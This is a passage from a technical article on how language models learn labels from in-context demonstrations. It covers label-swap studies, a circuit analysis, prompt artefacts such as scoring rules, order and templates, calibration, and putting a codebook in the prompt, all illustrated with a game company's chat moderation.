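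A defender of the theory could add a third possibility, that the labels in the prompt are random. This would explain why a model becomes uncertain for a while, but not why it would stay uncertain. Each swapped label has a probability of 50% if labels are random and 90% under the swapped mapping, which favours the swap by 1.8 to 1. If the model initially assigned random labels 1,000 times the probability of the swap, the uncertainty would last longer, but the swap would still become more probable after 12 demonstrations. To explain a permanent plateau, the theory would need a further assumption, for instance that the model gives each new demonstration less weight than the last.

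The theory also has difficulty explaining why the order of the demonstrations matters, since multiplying their likelihoods gives the same product in any order. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and swapped demonstrations, the answers tended to follow whichever kind came last. A Bayesian learner that expected the task to change partway through would do the same, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the theory.

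### How a model looks up labels in its prompt

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how the answer comes about inside three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). Each prompt listed up to 12 short sentences, each followed by an arrow and one of two arbitrary labels. The prompt ended with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model had to supply the label. In the company's case, the prompt might label insults "foo" and friendly messages "bar".

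The mechanism consists mostly of attention heads, small parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each label in the prompt becomes a slot that holds a key and a value. The value is the label itself, "foo" or "bar", and the key is the class of the sentence before it, such as "insult". About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy that class to the label's position.

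The model computes the class of the new sentence at the final arrow. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare that class with the keys and copy the values from the slots that match. If the new sentence is an insult, the reader heads attend mostly to the slots that follow insults, and the model outputs "foo".

To test this, Gao and Gao made two nearly identical prompts and transferred internal activity from one to the other. Swapping the labels throughout affected the answer through the values, while replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class affected it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class barely affected the answer, so the lookup depends on the class rather than the particular wording.

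Heads in the early layers act as a gate for the lookup by detecting whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the reader heads attend mainly to the first position in the prompt and copy nothing useful. The gate helps because most text contains no demonstrations, and a model that copied an earlier label after every arrow would usually be wrong. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. Roughly two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, make the model less likely to choose the label that appeared last. Without them, the model favours the most recent label.

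The readers have a limited amount of attention to share out. If n of the N slots match the new sentence, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching slots is:

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

Here L is the strength of a match, S is the pull of the first position and r covers the rest of the prompt. Gao and Gao fitted these values to 12-demonstration prompts. With them, the formula predicted the attention fairly well when each class had only one slot. With 18 demonstrations, it overestimated the attention to the matching slots for over 90% of the heads. One reader's total attention to the matching slots was 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine.

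Extra demonstrations therefore mostly split the same amount of attention, whereas under Bayes' rule each one would multiply the odds again. This could help explain why performance levels off, although Gao and Gao did not test that.

They also found distinctions that the models could not learn from any number of demonstrations, such as sorting words by their third letter. The models had no usable representation of these properties at the point where they had to answer. When the researchers wrote the missing keys into the slots by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup can evidently attach a new label only to a distinction the model already makes. If the company's model already represents the difference between betraying a teammate's position and ordinary tactical talk, a few demonstrations may be enough to teach it to label the betrayal "disruptive". If it doesn't, more demonstrations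 are unlikely to help.

### Labels that already mean something

With arbitrary labels, these components can largely reproduce the model's answers without the rest of the network's heads. Labels such as "disruptive" also bring in the meaning of the word. To separate the two influences, Gao and Gao ran the same prompts with ordinary and with swapped labels. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. If R is the pull of the demonstrations and P is the pull of the word's meaning, then:

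margin with ordinary labels = R + P

margin with swapped labels = R − P

The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Pull of demonstrations (R) | Pull of word meaning (P) | Margin with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The demonstrations and the prior both have more influence in larger models, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. The two are evenly balanced in the smallest model, while the largest favours the swapped label by about 3 to 1. The change is gradual, so models may not gain the ability to override a prior at any particular size. When the labels keep their ordinary meaning, the largest model favours the correct label by more than 800 to 1. A model can therefore follow the swap but be far less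 confident than it is with ordinary labels, as Kossen and colleagues found.

The circuit accounts for much of R but not for P. Even for R, Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to their account of Qwen3-4B, because many more heads can copy a word like "animal" than a made-up label. The influence of the word's meaning comes from elsewhere in the network, apparently largely from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Some heads reduce this influence, and their combined effect also grew with model size. The study doesn't explain how a model's concept of "disruptive" leads to its answer, which is the part a team with its own definition would most want to change.

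Instruction tuning made Qwen3-4B's pull towards familiar label meanings and its pull towards the new mapping each about 2.5 times as strong, and left the balance between them almost unchanged. Instruction tuning therefore does not always cause the tilt towards familiar meanings that Wei and colleagues saw in Flan-PaLM. Gao and Gao tested only short sentences, two classes and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so current frontier models may work differently.

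Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of size in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*. They analysed very simple networks with one or two layers, trained for in-context learning. The smaller networks keep only the most important features of the input, while the larger ones also use minor features and are more easily affected by noise. Real models are much more complicated, but if the result carries over, a larger model that picks up more of the moderators' rule may also pick up more of their mistakes.

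### A measure that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn swapped labels from a few demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for eight models on eight tasks. An answer counts towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the swapped label. No answer can match both, because the swap changes every label. For a positive review, for example, the true label is POS and the swapped label is NEG. The rate would therefore be zero whether a model followed the swap perfectly or ignored it.

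Without demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classified about 90.4% of the film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset. With one, two, four and eight swapped-label demonstrations, its accuracy was 86.6%, 76.4%, 68.6% and 47.4%. With eight, it agreed with the swapped labels on 52.6% of the sentences. This is close to chance, but accuracy had dropped far from 90.4% and was still falling when the experiment stopped. The average doesn't show whether the model was unsure about every sentence or followed the swapped labels on some and its prior on others.

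Some other models followed the swapped labels more often, while others hardly followed them at all. The base version of the same model, without instruction training, agreed with the swapped labels on 62.6% of the sentences. On a hate speech dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was 78.1% accurate with correct demonstrations and 36.4% with swapped ones, so the labels clearly influenced its answers. But Gemma-3-4B still gave the true label for 81.6% of the film-review sentences.

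Every prompt also kept the usual instruction to classify reviews as positive or negative. A model that gave the true label therefore followed the instruction but contradicted the demonstrations. Krishna Kumar's results fit a conflict between the instruction and the demonstrations better than a complete inability to learn.

### Learning new labels and ignoring bad ones

The company wants a model to learn its rule about sabotage without copying its moderators' mistakes. A model that ignores bad labels may be ignoring all labels, so it makes sense to test separately whether it can learn the rule and whether it avoids copying the mistakes.

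Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, varied the labels in demonstrations given to models that classify images into four categories. The labels were correct category names, the same names in shuffled order, or arbitrary words. Among the 11 open models, SmolVLM-2B's accuracy on natural images fell only from 80% to 73% when the demonstrations had correct names, but with arbitrary words it stayed near the chance level of 25%. Shuffling the names also made little difference, because the model made little use of which label was paired with which image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 32% to 80% with arbitrary words, but it was also one of the few models misled by shuffled names.

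Rostami also tested four commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro. All four could learn arbitrary words, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy with eight demonstrations. But Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% on natural images after four demonstrations with correct names. This suggests that a model can be good at learning new labels and still lose accuracy on a task it already knew. Because the names were correct, the drop doesn't measure resistance to misleading labels.

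The fall itself needs confirmation because it comes from a single run on at most 40 images. The 12% is below chance, which could mean that some answers matched none of the labels. The test with arbitrary words also used a stricter prompt that asked for a single word.

Some image models seem to learn from demonstrations without losing much of their existing ability. Across the five tasks in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, demonstrations raised accuracy on images that contradict the models' training by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ordinary images changed little. Demonstrations helped less where a model lacked the underlying visual skill, much as Gao and Gao's models failed on distinctions they didn't represent.

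Developers can also train a model to rely more on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on prompts from 22 datasets, with the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols. Because the symbols meant nothing, the models could find the right answer only by using the demonstrations. On 11 other datasets, with new symbols and no instructions, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points. However, the smallest model lost 6.3 points on prompts with instructions and meaningful labels.

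Symbol tuning also raised agreement with swapped labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although the training contained no swapped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues report that agreement was still not significantly better than chance on average. The models had started far below chance, so the training mostly weakened their tendency to follow the labels' usual meanings, without making them favour the swapped ones.

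### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating experiments with different kinds of labels as the same test. Random labels contain no alternative rule, so it is reasonable for a model to fall back on its prior. Random labels can therefore do little harm even if models can learn from consistent ones. Arbitrary labels follow a consistent rule and have no familiar meaning that conflicts with it. Swapped labels also follow a consistent rule, but it contradicts the meaning of the words, and they are the hardest to follow.

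Differences between models explain part of the remaining variation. Within a family, larger models tend to give more weight to the demonstrations, but a model's training can matter more than its size. After eight demonstrations with swapped labels, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the swap on most film-review sentences. GPT-3, which has over 20 times as many parameters, only reached chance with 32 demonstrations, averaged over several tasks. The comparison is rough, but it makes it implausible that models start to follow swapped labels at a fixed size.

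Tasks that depend on a distinction the model lacks are much harder than sorting praise from complaint, as the third-letter example shows. When a model can barely do a task, random labels can't lower its accuracy much, as with several models in the study by Min and colleagues. The model's probabilities can also change without affecting its accuracy, especially with only 16 demonstrations.

Unlike the rules in all of these experiments, the company's rule agrees with the ordinary meaning of "disruptive" on most messages. It therefore conflicts with that meaning less than a complete label swap would, but most demonstrations don't distinguish it from ordinary moderation. The model could treat the few that do as labelling errors, unless they share a feature that it already represents. A closer test would change the labels for a single kind of message, such as those giving away a teammate's position,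 and check whether the model applies the change to new messages of that kind without changing its other answers.

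## Gains that come from the prompt and not from the labels

In the company's example, demonstrations raised accuracy from 80% to 87%, and demonstrations with shuffled labels produced four of those seven points. Gains that remain when the labels are shuffled are prompt artefacts. They can come from the answer format, the scoring rule, the label words, the mix and order of the labels, or the layout of the template, none of which contains information about sabotage.

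### Answers that the scoring rule misses

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* sorts outputs into three groups. Some fall outside the list of labels, such as "toxic" when the labels are "disruptive" and "acceptable". Others mean a listed label but take a form the scoring program doesn't recognise, such as "disruption". The rest are readable. Demonstrations can raise the score by making more outputs readable, since unreadable ones count as errors, or by correcting wrong answers that were already readable. Only a net gain in correct answers among outputs that were already readable means that the model judges the texts better.

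Across nine classification datasets, most of the gain from adding five random demonstrations to the prompt came from getting models to answer in a readable form. On hate speech, the readable answers got worse in every model tested. An instruction listing the permitted labels did about as well as the demonstrations, so a team should try one before attributing a gain to its labelled examples.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with up to eight demonstrations. A single demonstration raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.525 to 0.865. The instruction already named the four topics and asked for only the name, and one labelled article can't show where the boundaries between them lie. Nearly all of this gain must therefore be an artefact, most likely of format. With eight demonstrations the score fell back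 to 0.553. Eight short news items fill only a small part of the model's context window, so Dwivedi and Soni's suggestion that the prompt had become too long is unlikely to be right.

In the same study, the scoring program badly distorted the results of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Llama 3.3 70B | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers, first program | 19.5% | 76.0% |
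| Macro-F1, first program | 0.796 | 0.256 |
| Unreadable answers, second program | 0% | 2.0% |
| Macro-F1, second program | 0.907 | 0.785 |

Demonstrations did make this model worse, but the first program overstated the decline more than fourfold, and it is unclear why. Dwivedi and Soni say that the model put its label inside a sentence, where the first program couldn't find it. As printed, however, that program searches the whole output and would have found the label in the sentence they quote. That sentence is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed for an answer.

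Mathematics problems show the effect of format more clearly. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) told open models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Common scoring programs for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, instead took the last number in the output, so they marked some correct answers wrong. Worked examples seemed to help under this scoring rule, but when the program took the boxed answer, strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B generally did at least as well without examples.

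The researchers also masked parts of the examples while using the old scoring rule. When they replaced the question and the reasoning with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is", the examples still raised the score. The benefit disappeared when they masked that phrase too, so the examples had mostly shown the models how to finish an answer. Weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did gain from examples even with correct scoring.

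Unsurprisingly, the examples taught strong models nothing else. The correct answer to a sum is the same in every dataset, so the models had no dataset-specific mapping to learn. The result shows how large a format effect can be, but not that labels are useless for a task like the company's.

### Label words, frequent labels and recent labels

Even when every answer is readable, a prompt can bias the model towards one label regardless of the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports three such biases in GPT-3.

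The first bias is towards words that are common in the model's training text. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a label's name was and how often the model chose it was 0.67. Renaming a label can therefore change a team's score even if the team's standard for applying that label stays the same.

GPT-3 was also biased towards labels that appeared often in the demonstrations. One demonstration can therefore be worse than none, because the model tends to repeat that demonstration's label. On the same 14 topics, the average accuracy of a smaller GPT-3 model fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

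The third bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the second. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the smaller model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reversing the order of two demonstrations changed its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The "brake" heads that Gao and Gao found in newer models counteract this bias.

### The order of demonstrations

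Four demonstrations can appear in 24 orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all of them on film reviews with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. For some models, accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to over 85%. Most bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with the next smaller version.

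The effect is much weaker in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano on topic classification, exam questions and mathematics. For each task, they used ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets of demonstrations. GPT-5 nano was no steadier than the open models, at 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 across sets. Some of its variation may arise because commercial models can answer the same prompt differently between runs.

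With a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten random orders will typically beat the worst by about six points, nearly the whole gain in the company's example. Good orders are also hard to reuse. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than an average order on another. Li and colleagues could find good orders by testing many of them on further labelled examples, but results kept improving until they used about 250, five times as many as the company has.

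The order of demonstrations may matter less in very long prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which models became much less sensitive to order when given hundreds of demonstrations.

### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labels. They keep the prompt and its demonstrations but replace the text to be labelled with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should find both labels equally likely. In one prompt with a negative and a positive review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

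calibrated score of a label = P(label | prompt, text) / P(label | prompt, empty input)

Suppose that, with the company's prompt, the model gives "N/A" a 30% probability of being disruptive and 70% of being acceptable. It gives a new chat message 40% and 60%, so it would normally label the message "acceptable". Calibration divides the message's probabilities by those for "N/A", which gives 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 for "disruptive" and 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for "acceptable". Rescaled to add up to 100%, these scores become 61% and 39%, so the label changes to "disruptive".

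With two labels, calibration is the same as moving the threshold. The company would flag a message when its probability of being disruptive exceeds 30% instead of 50%. This can help a great deal when bias is the main problem. With four demonstrations on a news dataset, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made practically no difference on film reviews with eight demonstrations, where the model's accuracy was already 95.6%.

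Moving the threshold can't change how the model ranks the messages. If a message that gives away a hiding place gets a 20% probability of being disruptive and a harmless tactical remark gets 25%, any threshold that flags the first also flags the second. To learn the company's rule, the model would have to rank the first message above the second.

Calibration also assumes that an empty input should score 50:50, so it may flag too many messages when disruptive ones are rare. Accuracy also depends on which empty input is used. In one test on film reviews, calibration raised accuracy from 66.5% to between 69.1% (with "the" as the input) and 79.4% (with "the man"). Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy considerably but that results still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. The method requires the probabilities of the labels, which not every commercial service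 provides, and it doesn't help with answers that the scoring program can't read.

### Small changes of template

The template is the fixed layout around the texts and labels. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared ten templates on each of 53 tasks. They changed only capitalization, spacing, separators and the numbering of options, and kept the demonstrations and their order the same. The median gap between the best and worst template was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points.

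A prompt layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so which of two models did better could depend on the layout. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different layout.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring rule creates much of this sensitivity to the prompt. They wrote 12 templates per task, with different wording and answer formats, and tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One common rule ignores the model's written answer and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this rule, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on a science exam ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the written answers and judged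 whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

This is a serious objection to the earlier figures, because Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by probability. Their other scoring rule, which checked whether the output began with the right answer, gave even larger gaps but is also rigid. A team doesn't necessarily need a second model to judge answers. For mathematics, Hua and colleagues found that a carefully written program that recognises equivalent answers was about as stable. Such a program should be much easier to write for two fixed labels.

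However, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. In the same study, people checked answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. That share was 48% on the hardest dataset, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The average barely changed because a template that made some answers wrong corrected others.

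In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example. A single template was rarely best or worst for every text.

If the company changed the prompt's wording, accuracy could stay at 80% while the 10 disagreements shifted to different messages. The company should check that a disagreement persists across several templates before concluding that its standard differs from the model's there.

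Most of these tests use questions with factual answers. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares them with questions about beliefs and values, to separate general prompt noise from instability specific to subjective questions. Moderation depends partly on judgement, so its labels may well be less stable than answers to a science exam.

### Demonstrations that all carry one label

The bias towards frequent labels is strongest when the demonstrations contain only one label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested this with six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters that had no instruction training. In the main task, the models had to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", and every scored test item described a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less in all six models and zero in four, compared with 51% to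 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels.

These figures overstate the fall in accuracy because they measure it only on the label missing from the demonstrations. A model that always answered "cat" would score 0% on this measure but 50% on an even mix of cats and dogs. Liu left out the cat examples because the models would trivially get them right.

Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. A single corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

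Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five short words, most of them nonsense: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog", which suggests that repetition of a single label was not the whole problem. Liu concludes that models treat the words in the label position as a complete list of permitted answers.

The 0.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tiny probability for "dog" is normal when nothing in the prompt calls for that word. In a related test with four animals and no demonstrations, the models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2%. They were still 80% to 95% accurate, because accuracy depended only on which label word was most probable. A comparison with balanced demonstrations is more convincing. When "dog" was missing from the labels in the four-animal test, its probability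 was 1.6 to 9.4 times lower than when all four labels appeared.

If eight labels in a row are "cat", it may also be reasonable to infer that perhaps the task is to answer "cat". Liu accepts that a Bayesian learner could infer this, but argues that such a learner would not respond to varied nonsense labels by choosing more nonsense. Yet someone who saw eight examples answered with words like "foo" and "vex" would probably expect another such word, even without knowing which one.

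Liu also argues from the models' internal activity. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, and the upper layers then changed the answer to the demonstrated label. Liu takes this to mean that copying overrides inference. But a model can recognise that a text describes a dog and still infer that the prompt calls for "cat".

The effect may be smaller in chat models. An instruction-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using its normal chat format, had a gap of only 18 points between one-label and balanced demonstrations. Calibration was less effective and left a gap of 40 points in the dog and cat task.

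Whether or not the inference is reasonable, it harms a team that never meant to suggest a constant answer. This can easily happen by accident when a label is rare. In the collection of tweets with a base rate of 5.8%, the chance that eight random demonstrations are all negative is:

0.942⁸ ≈ 0.62

So 62% of random prompts would contain no hateful tweet, and about 93% would contain at most one. Even a random sample of 50 tweets would contain none about 5% of the time. The company's 50 messages are safer because 20 of them are disruptive, and eight drawn at random would all be acceptable only about 1% of the time. If the company drew demonstrations from ordinary chat, where disruption is presumably much rarer, it would face the same problem.

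The simplest precaution is to choose demonstrations with both labels and mix their order. But using equal numbers of each label can make a rare label seem common and lead the model to flag too many messages. The company should check what share of messages the model flags, as well as its accuracy.

### A ladder of control prompts

A team can separate these influences by building its prompt in stages and scoring each stage on the same new messages. The table does this for the company's 50 demonstrations, using invented scores that split the four-point gain from the prompt into smaller steps.

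| Prompt | What it adds | What the step isolates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | The task and the names of the labels | Starting point: the prior and any written rule | 80% |
| Format only | A blank example showing the layout and both permitted answers | Answer format and parsing | 82% |
| Unlabelled texts | The 50 messages, without labels | Knowing what kind of text to expect | 83% |
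| Shuffled labels | The 50 labels, assigned at random | The mix and order of labels, and any harm from false pairings | 84% |
| True labels | The correct label for each message | The pairing of texts and labels | 87% |

Min and colleagues showed that the lower stages can matter a great deal. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with unrelated sentences reduced performance by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label from the text. Both changes usually reduced performance more than using random labels from the correct list did. Current models that follow instructions well may gain much less from the lower stages, especially if the first prompt already specifies the labels and the answer format.

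All five prompts should otherwise be identical, and the team should report the share of unreadable answers for each. It should also repeat the last three stages with the messages in several orders, and repeat the shuffled stage with several reassignments. Changing only the order of the demonstrations can change accuracy by a couple of points, which is more than some of the steps in the table.

Kossen and colleagues found that a model's predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, so shuffled labels can teach it an accidental pattern. The gain from shuffled to true labels then overstates learning, as in the earlier example with scores of 80%, 74% and 85%. Comparing true labels with the other prompts in the ladder helps to detect this. If the format-only and unlabelled prompts in that example scored 82% and 83%, true labels would still beat shuffled labels by 11 points, but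 they would beat the best prompt without labels by only two. The company should report both differences and use the smaller one to decide whether its labels are worth including.

The smaller figure can understate what the model has learned from the labels, because long lists of demonstrations sometimes lower accuracy even when the labels help. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lost accuracy on news topics even with correct labels and a better scoring program, but it may still have learned something from the labels.

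Shuffling can also hide learning when one label dominates. If all eight demonstrations are negative, every shuffle produces the same prompt, so the last step is necessarily zero. If one of the eight is positive, a random shuffle leaves the prompt unchanged one time in eight and otherwise mislabels only two of the texts.

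## What labels record: written rules, annotators' habits and noise

The gain from replacing shuffled labels with true ones measures how much a model learns from the pairing of texts and labels, but not what it learns. The company's moderators may share a habit that isn't in the written rule. A model that learns the habit can then score as well as one that learns the rule, because the company scores both against those moderators' labels.

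### Four sources of one label

Suppose a player writes "maybe check the red barn lol" in a channel that both teams can read, while a teammate is hiding in the barn. The company's rule against giving away hiding places doesn't mention hints or jokes. A moderator marks the message as disruptive. At least four things could explain that label.

| Source | Why the moderator chose "disruptive" | What further labelling would show |
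|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A hint is a way of telling | A newcomer who has only the rule chooses the same label |
| Unwritten convention | The moderators once agreed that hints count if the location is right | Trained moderators agree, but newcomers often don't |
| Personal view | This moderator dislikes all joking with opponents | The moderator repeats the label, but colleagues differ |
| Plain error | The moderator pressed the wrong button | The moderator changes the label on a second look |

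The explanations imply different labels for other messages. Under the convention, a model should let a false hint pass, but the moderator who dislikes joking with opponents would flag it too. If the label is an error, the model should learn nothing from it.

A small dataset with one label per message can't support the comparisons in the last column. For example, three hints among the 50 messages might all be marked disruptive even if the moderators have no firm convention about hints. If the moderators were evenly split on hints and each message went to one of them at random, this would happen one time in eight.

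Unwritten conventions can strongly affect labels. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) compare two published results for a codebook on how politicians claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. Coders who had several rounds of training reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the gap may arise because training also teaches people to apply the written rules more carefully, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the trained coders had settled questions without adding the answers to the codebook.

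Tai and Li propose a way to sort disagreements between a model and the labels. For each common type of error, a researcher reads five to ten of the texts and checks whether the codebook settles how to label them. If it clearly supports the human label, the model is wrong. If it clearly supports the model's answer, or if similar texts have different labels, the labels are suspect. If the codebook is unclear, a clarification may settle the matter, or the researchers may have to invent a new criterion. The barn message probably needs a new criterion, because someone at the company has to decide whether hints count.

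Using this procedure, the researchers found inconsistent labels in the dataset on political violence in Pakistan. Some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were labelled as attacks on civilians, while nearly identical reports were labelled as attacks on combatants. Because the dataset had only one final label for each report, the researchers couldn't tell whether the coders had disagreed or made mistakes.

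### Putting the codebook in the prompt

A team can give a model the written rule directly instead of hoping it infers the rule from labels. Halterman and Keith set out a five-stage framework for this in *Codebook LLMs*. The team first rewrites its codebook in a consistent format, with a definition, clarifications and examples for each label. It then runs tests that need no labelled texts, measures zero-shot accuracy on a small labelled set, analyses the errors, and fine-tunes a model if prompting isn't good enough.

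Reformatting the codebook can help on its own. On news reports of American protests, it raised Mistral-7B's F1, averaged over categories in proportion to their size, from 0.51 to 0.65. On sentences from party manifestos, which have up to 142 possible categories, it made almost no difference.

There are four label-free tests:

- The model should answer only with labels from the codebook.
- Given a definition copied from the codebook, it should return the matching label.
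- It should correctly label examples copied from the codebook.
- Its answers should stay the same when the categories appear in a different order.

Three of the four small open models that Halterman and Keith tried did well on the first three tests, which require little more than matching text. The researchers dropped the fourth model at this point, before using any labels on it. All four models changed some answers when the order changed.

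Passing these tests doesn't show that a model applies the rules to new texts, so Halterman and Keith added three tests that use labelled data. In one, they wrote into the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both changes are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly on this test. They also did worse when Halterman and Keith replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" or moved the names to other definitions. Mistral-7B put one manifesto sentence about education funding in the welfare category, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

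He and colleagues adapted some of these tests to political events in which one party acts towards another. The coding rules are demanding. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. The full written guidance raised average macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. Short definitions alone raised it to 0.574, about two thirds of that gain, while one labelled example per category (15 in all), without definitions, raised it only to 0.490. For models of this size (7 to 9 billion parameters), a few sentences of definition helped more than 15 labelled examples.

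But the models did not apply the guidance consistently. On a subset of 312 examples, reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the predictions, even with the full guidance. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On a simpler task with only two labels, like the company's, the reversal still changed 13.6% of predictions. He and colleagues didn't test human coders in the same way. People may be sensitive to order too, though probably less so once they know the codebook well.

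When the researchers reassigned the category names to other definitions, F1 against the new mapping was only 0.081 with the full guidance. This figure understates the models' ability to follow definitions, because the prompt's instructions still used the names in their old senses, for example in a rule about when to choose "PROTEST", and so contradicted the new definitions. In a fairer test with neutral names, the models scored 0.519 with the full guidance, but only 0.152 with demonstrations and no definitions. The models evidently do use definitions when the names are uninformative.

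Demonstrations can help a model follow a new definition attached to a familiar label name. Mishra and colleagues also ran their test of reassigned definitions with demonstrations similar to the text being labelled, using three political codebooks. When the demonstrations kept their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 under the new mapping was between 0.021 and 0.025. When the researchers relabelled the same demonstrations to match the new definitions, it rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. A company that revises its rule but leaves old examples in the prompt may therefore keep getting labels that follow the old rule. The effect could well be weaker for a small revision than for a complete exchange of names, and borrowed toxicity definitions did shift models' answers in experiments by Casanova and colleagues.

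A model's errors can also help to improve the codebook. Fusaroli (2026), in *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models*, describes a workshop at Aarhus University where researchers used models to annotate how children and their caregivers repair misunderstandings in conversation. He values a model that applies the codebook literally, because its disagreements with experts expose unwritten rules, gaps and cases where the codebook's wording is ambiguous. However, the tests above show that models don't always apply a codebook literally, so some disagreements will come from the model's prior, and somebody has to read the texts to find out which.

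Tai and Li used labelled data to find gaps in the Pakistan codebook, then revised the definitions in the prompt. The codebook's definition of "assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a clarification also let coders use the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li made targeting an explicit condition and rewrote the vague catch-all category "other". On 1,045 new documents, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, while the average over all categories changed little.

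A higher F1 after such a revision means the model reproduces the existing labels better, but the new wording may still be wrong. Some revisions also help only one model. On the codebook about claiming credit, a change based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for the affected category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

### A rule that nobody holds

Many datasets contain a single label per text that is really a majority vote. Merging votes can produce a standard that no annotator holds. Suppose three moderators have different views on three kinds of message that the rule leaves open:

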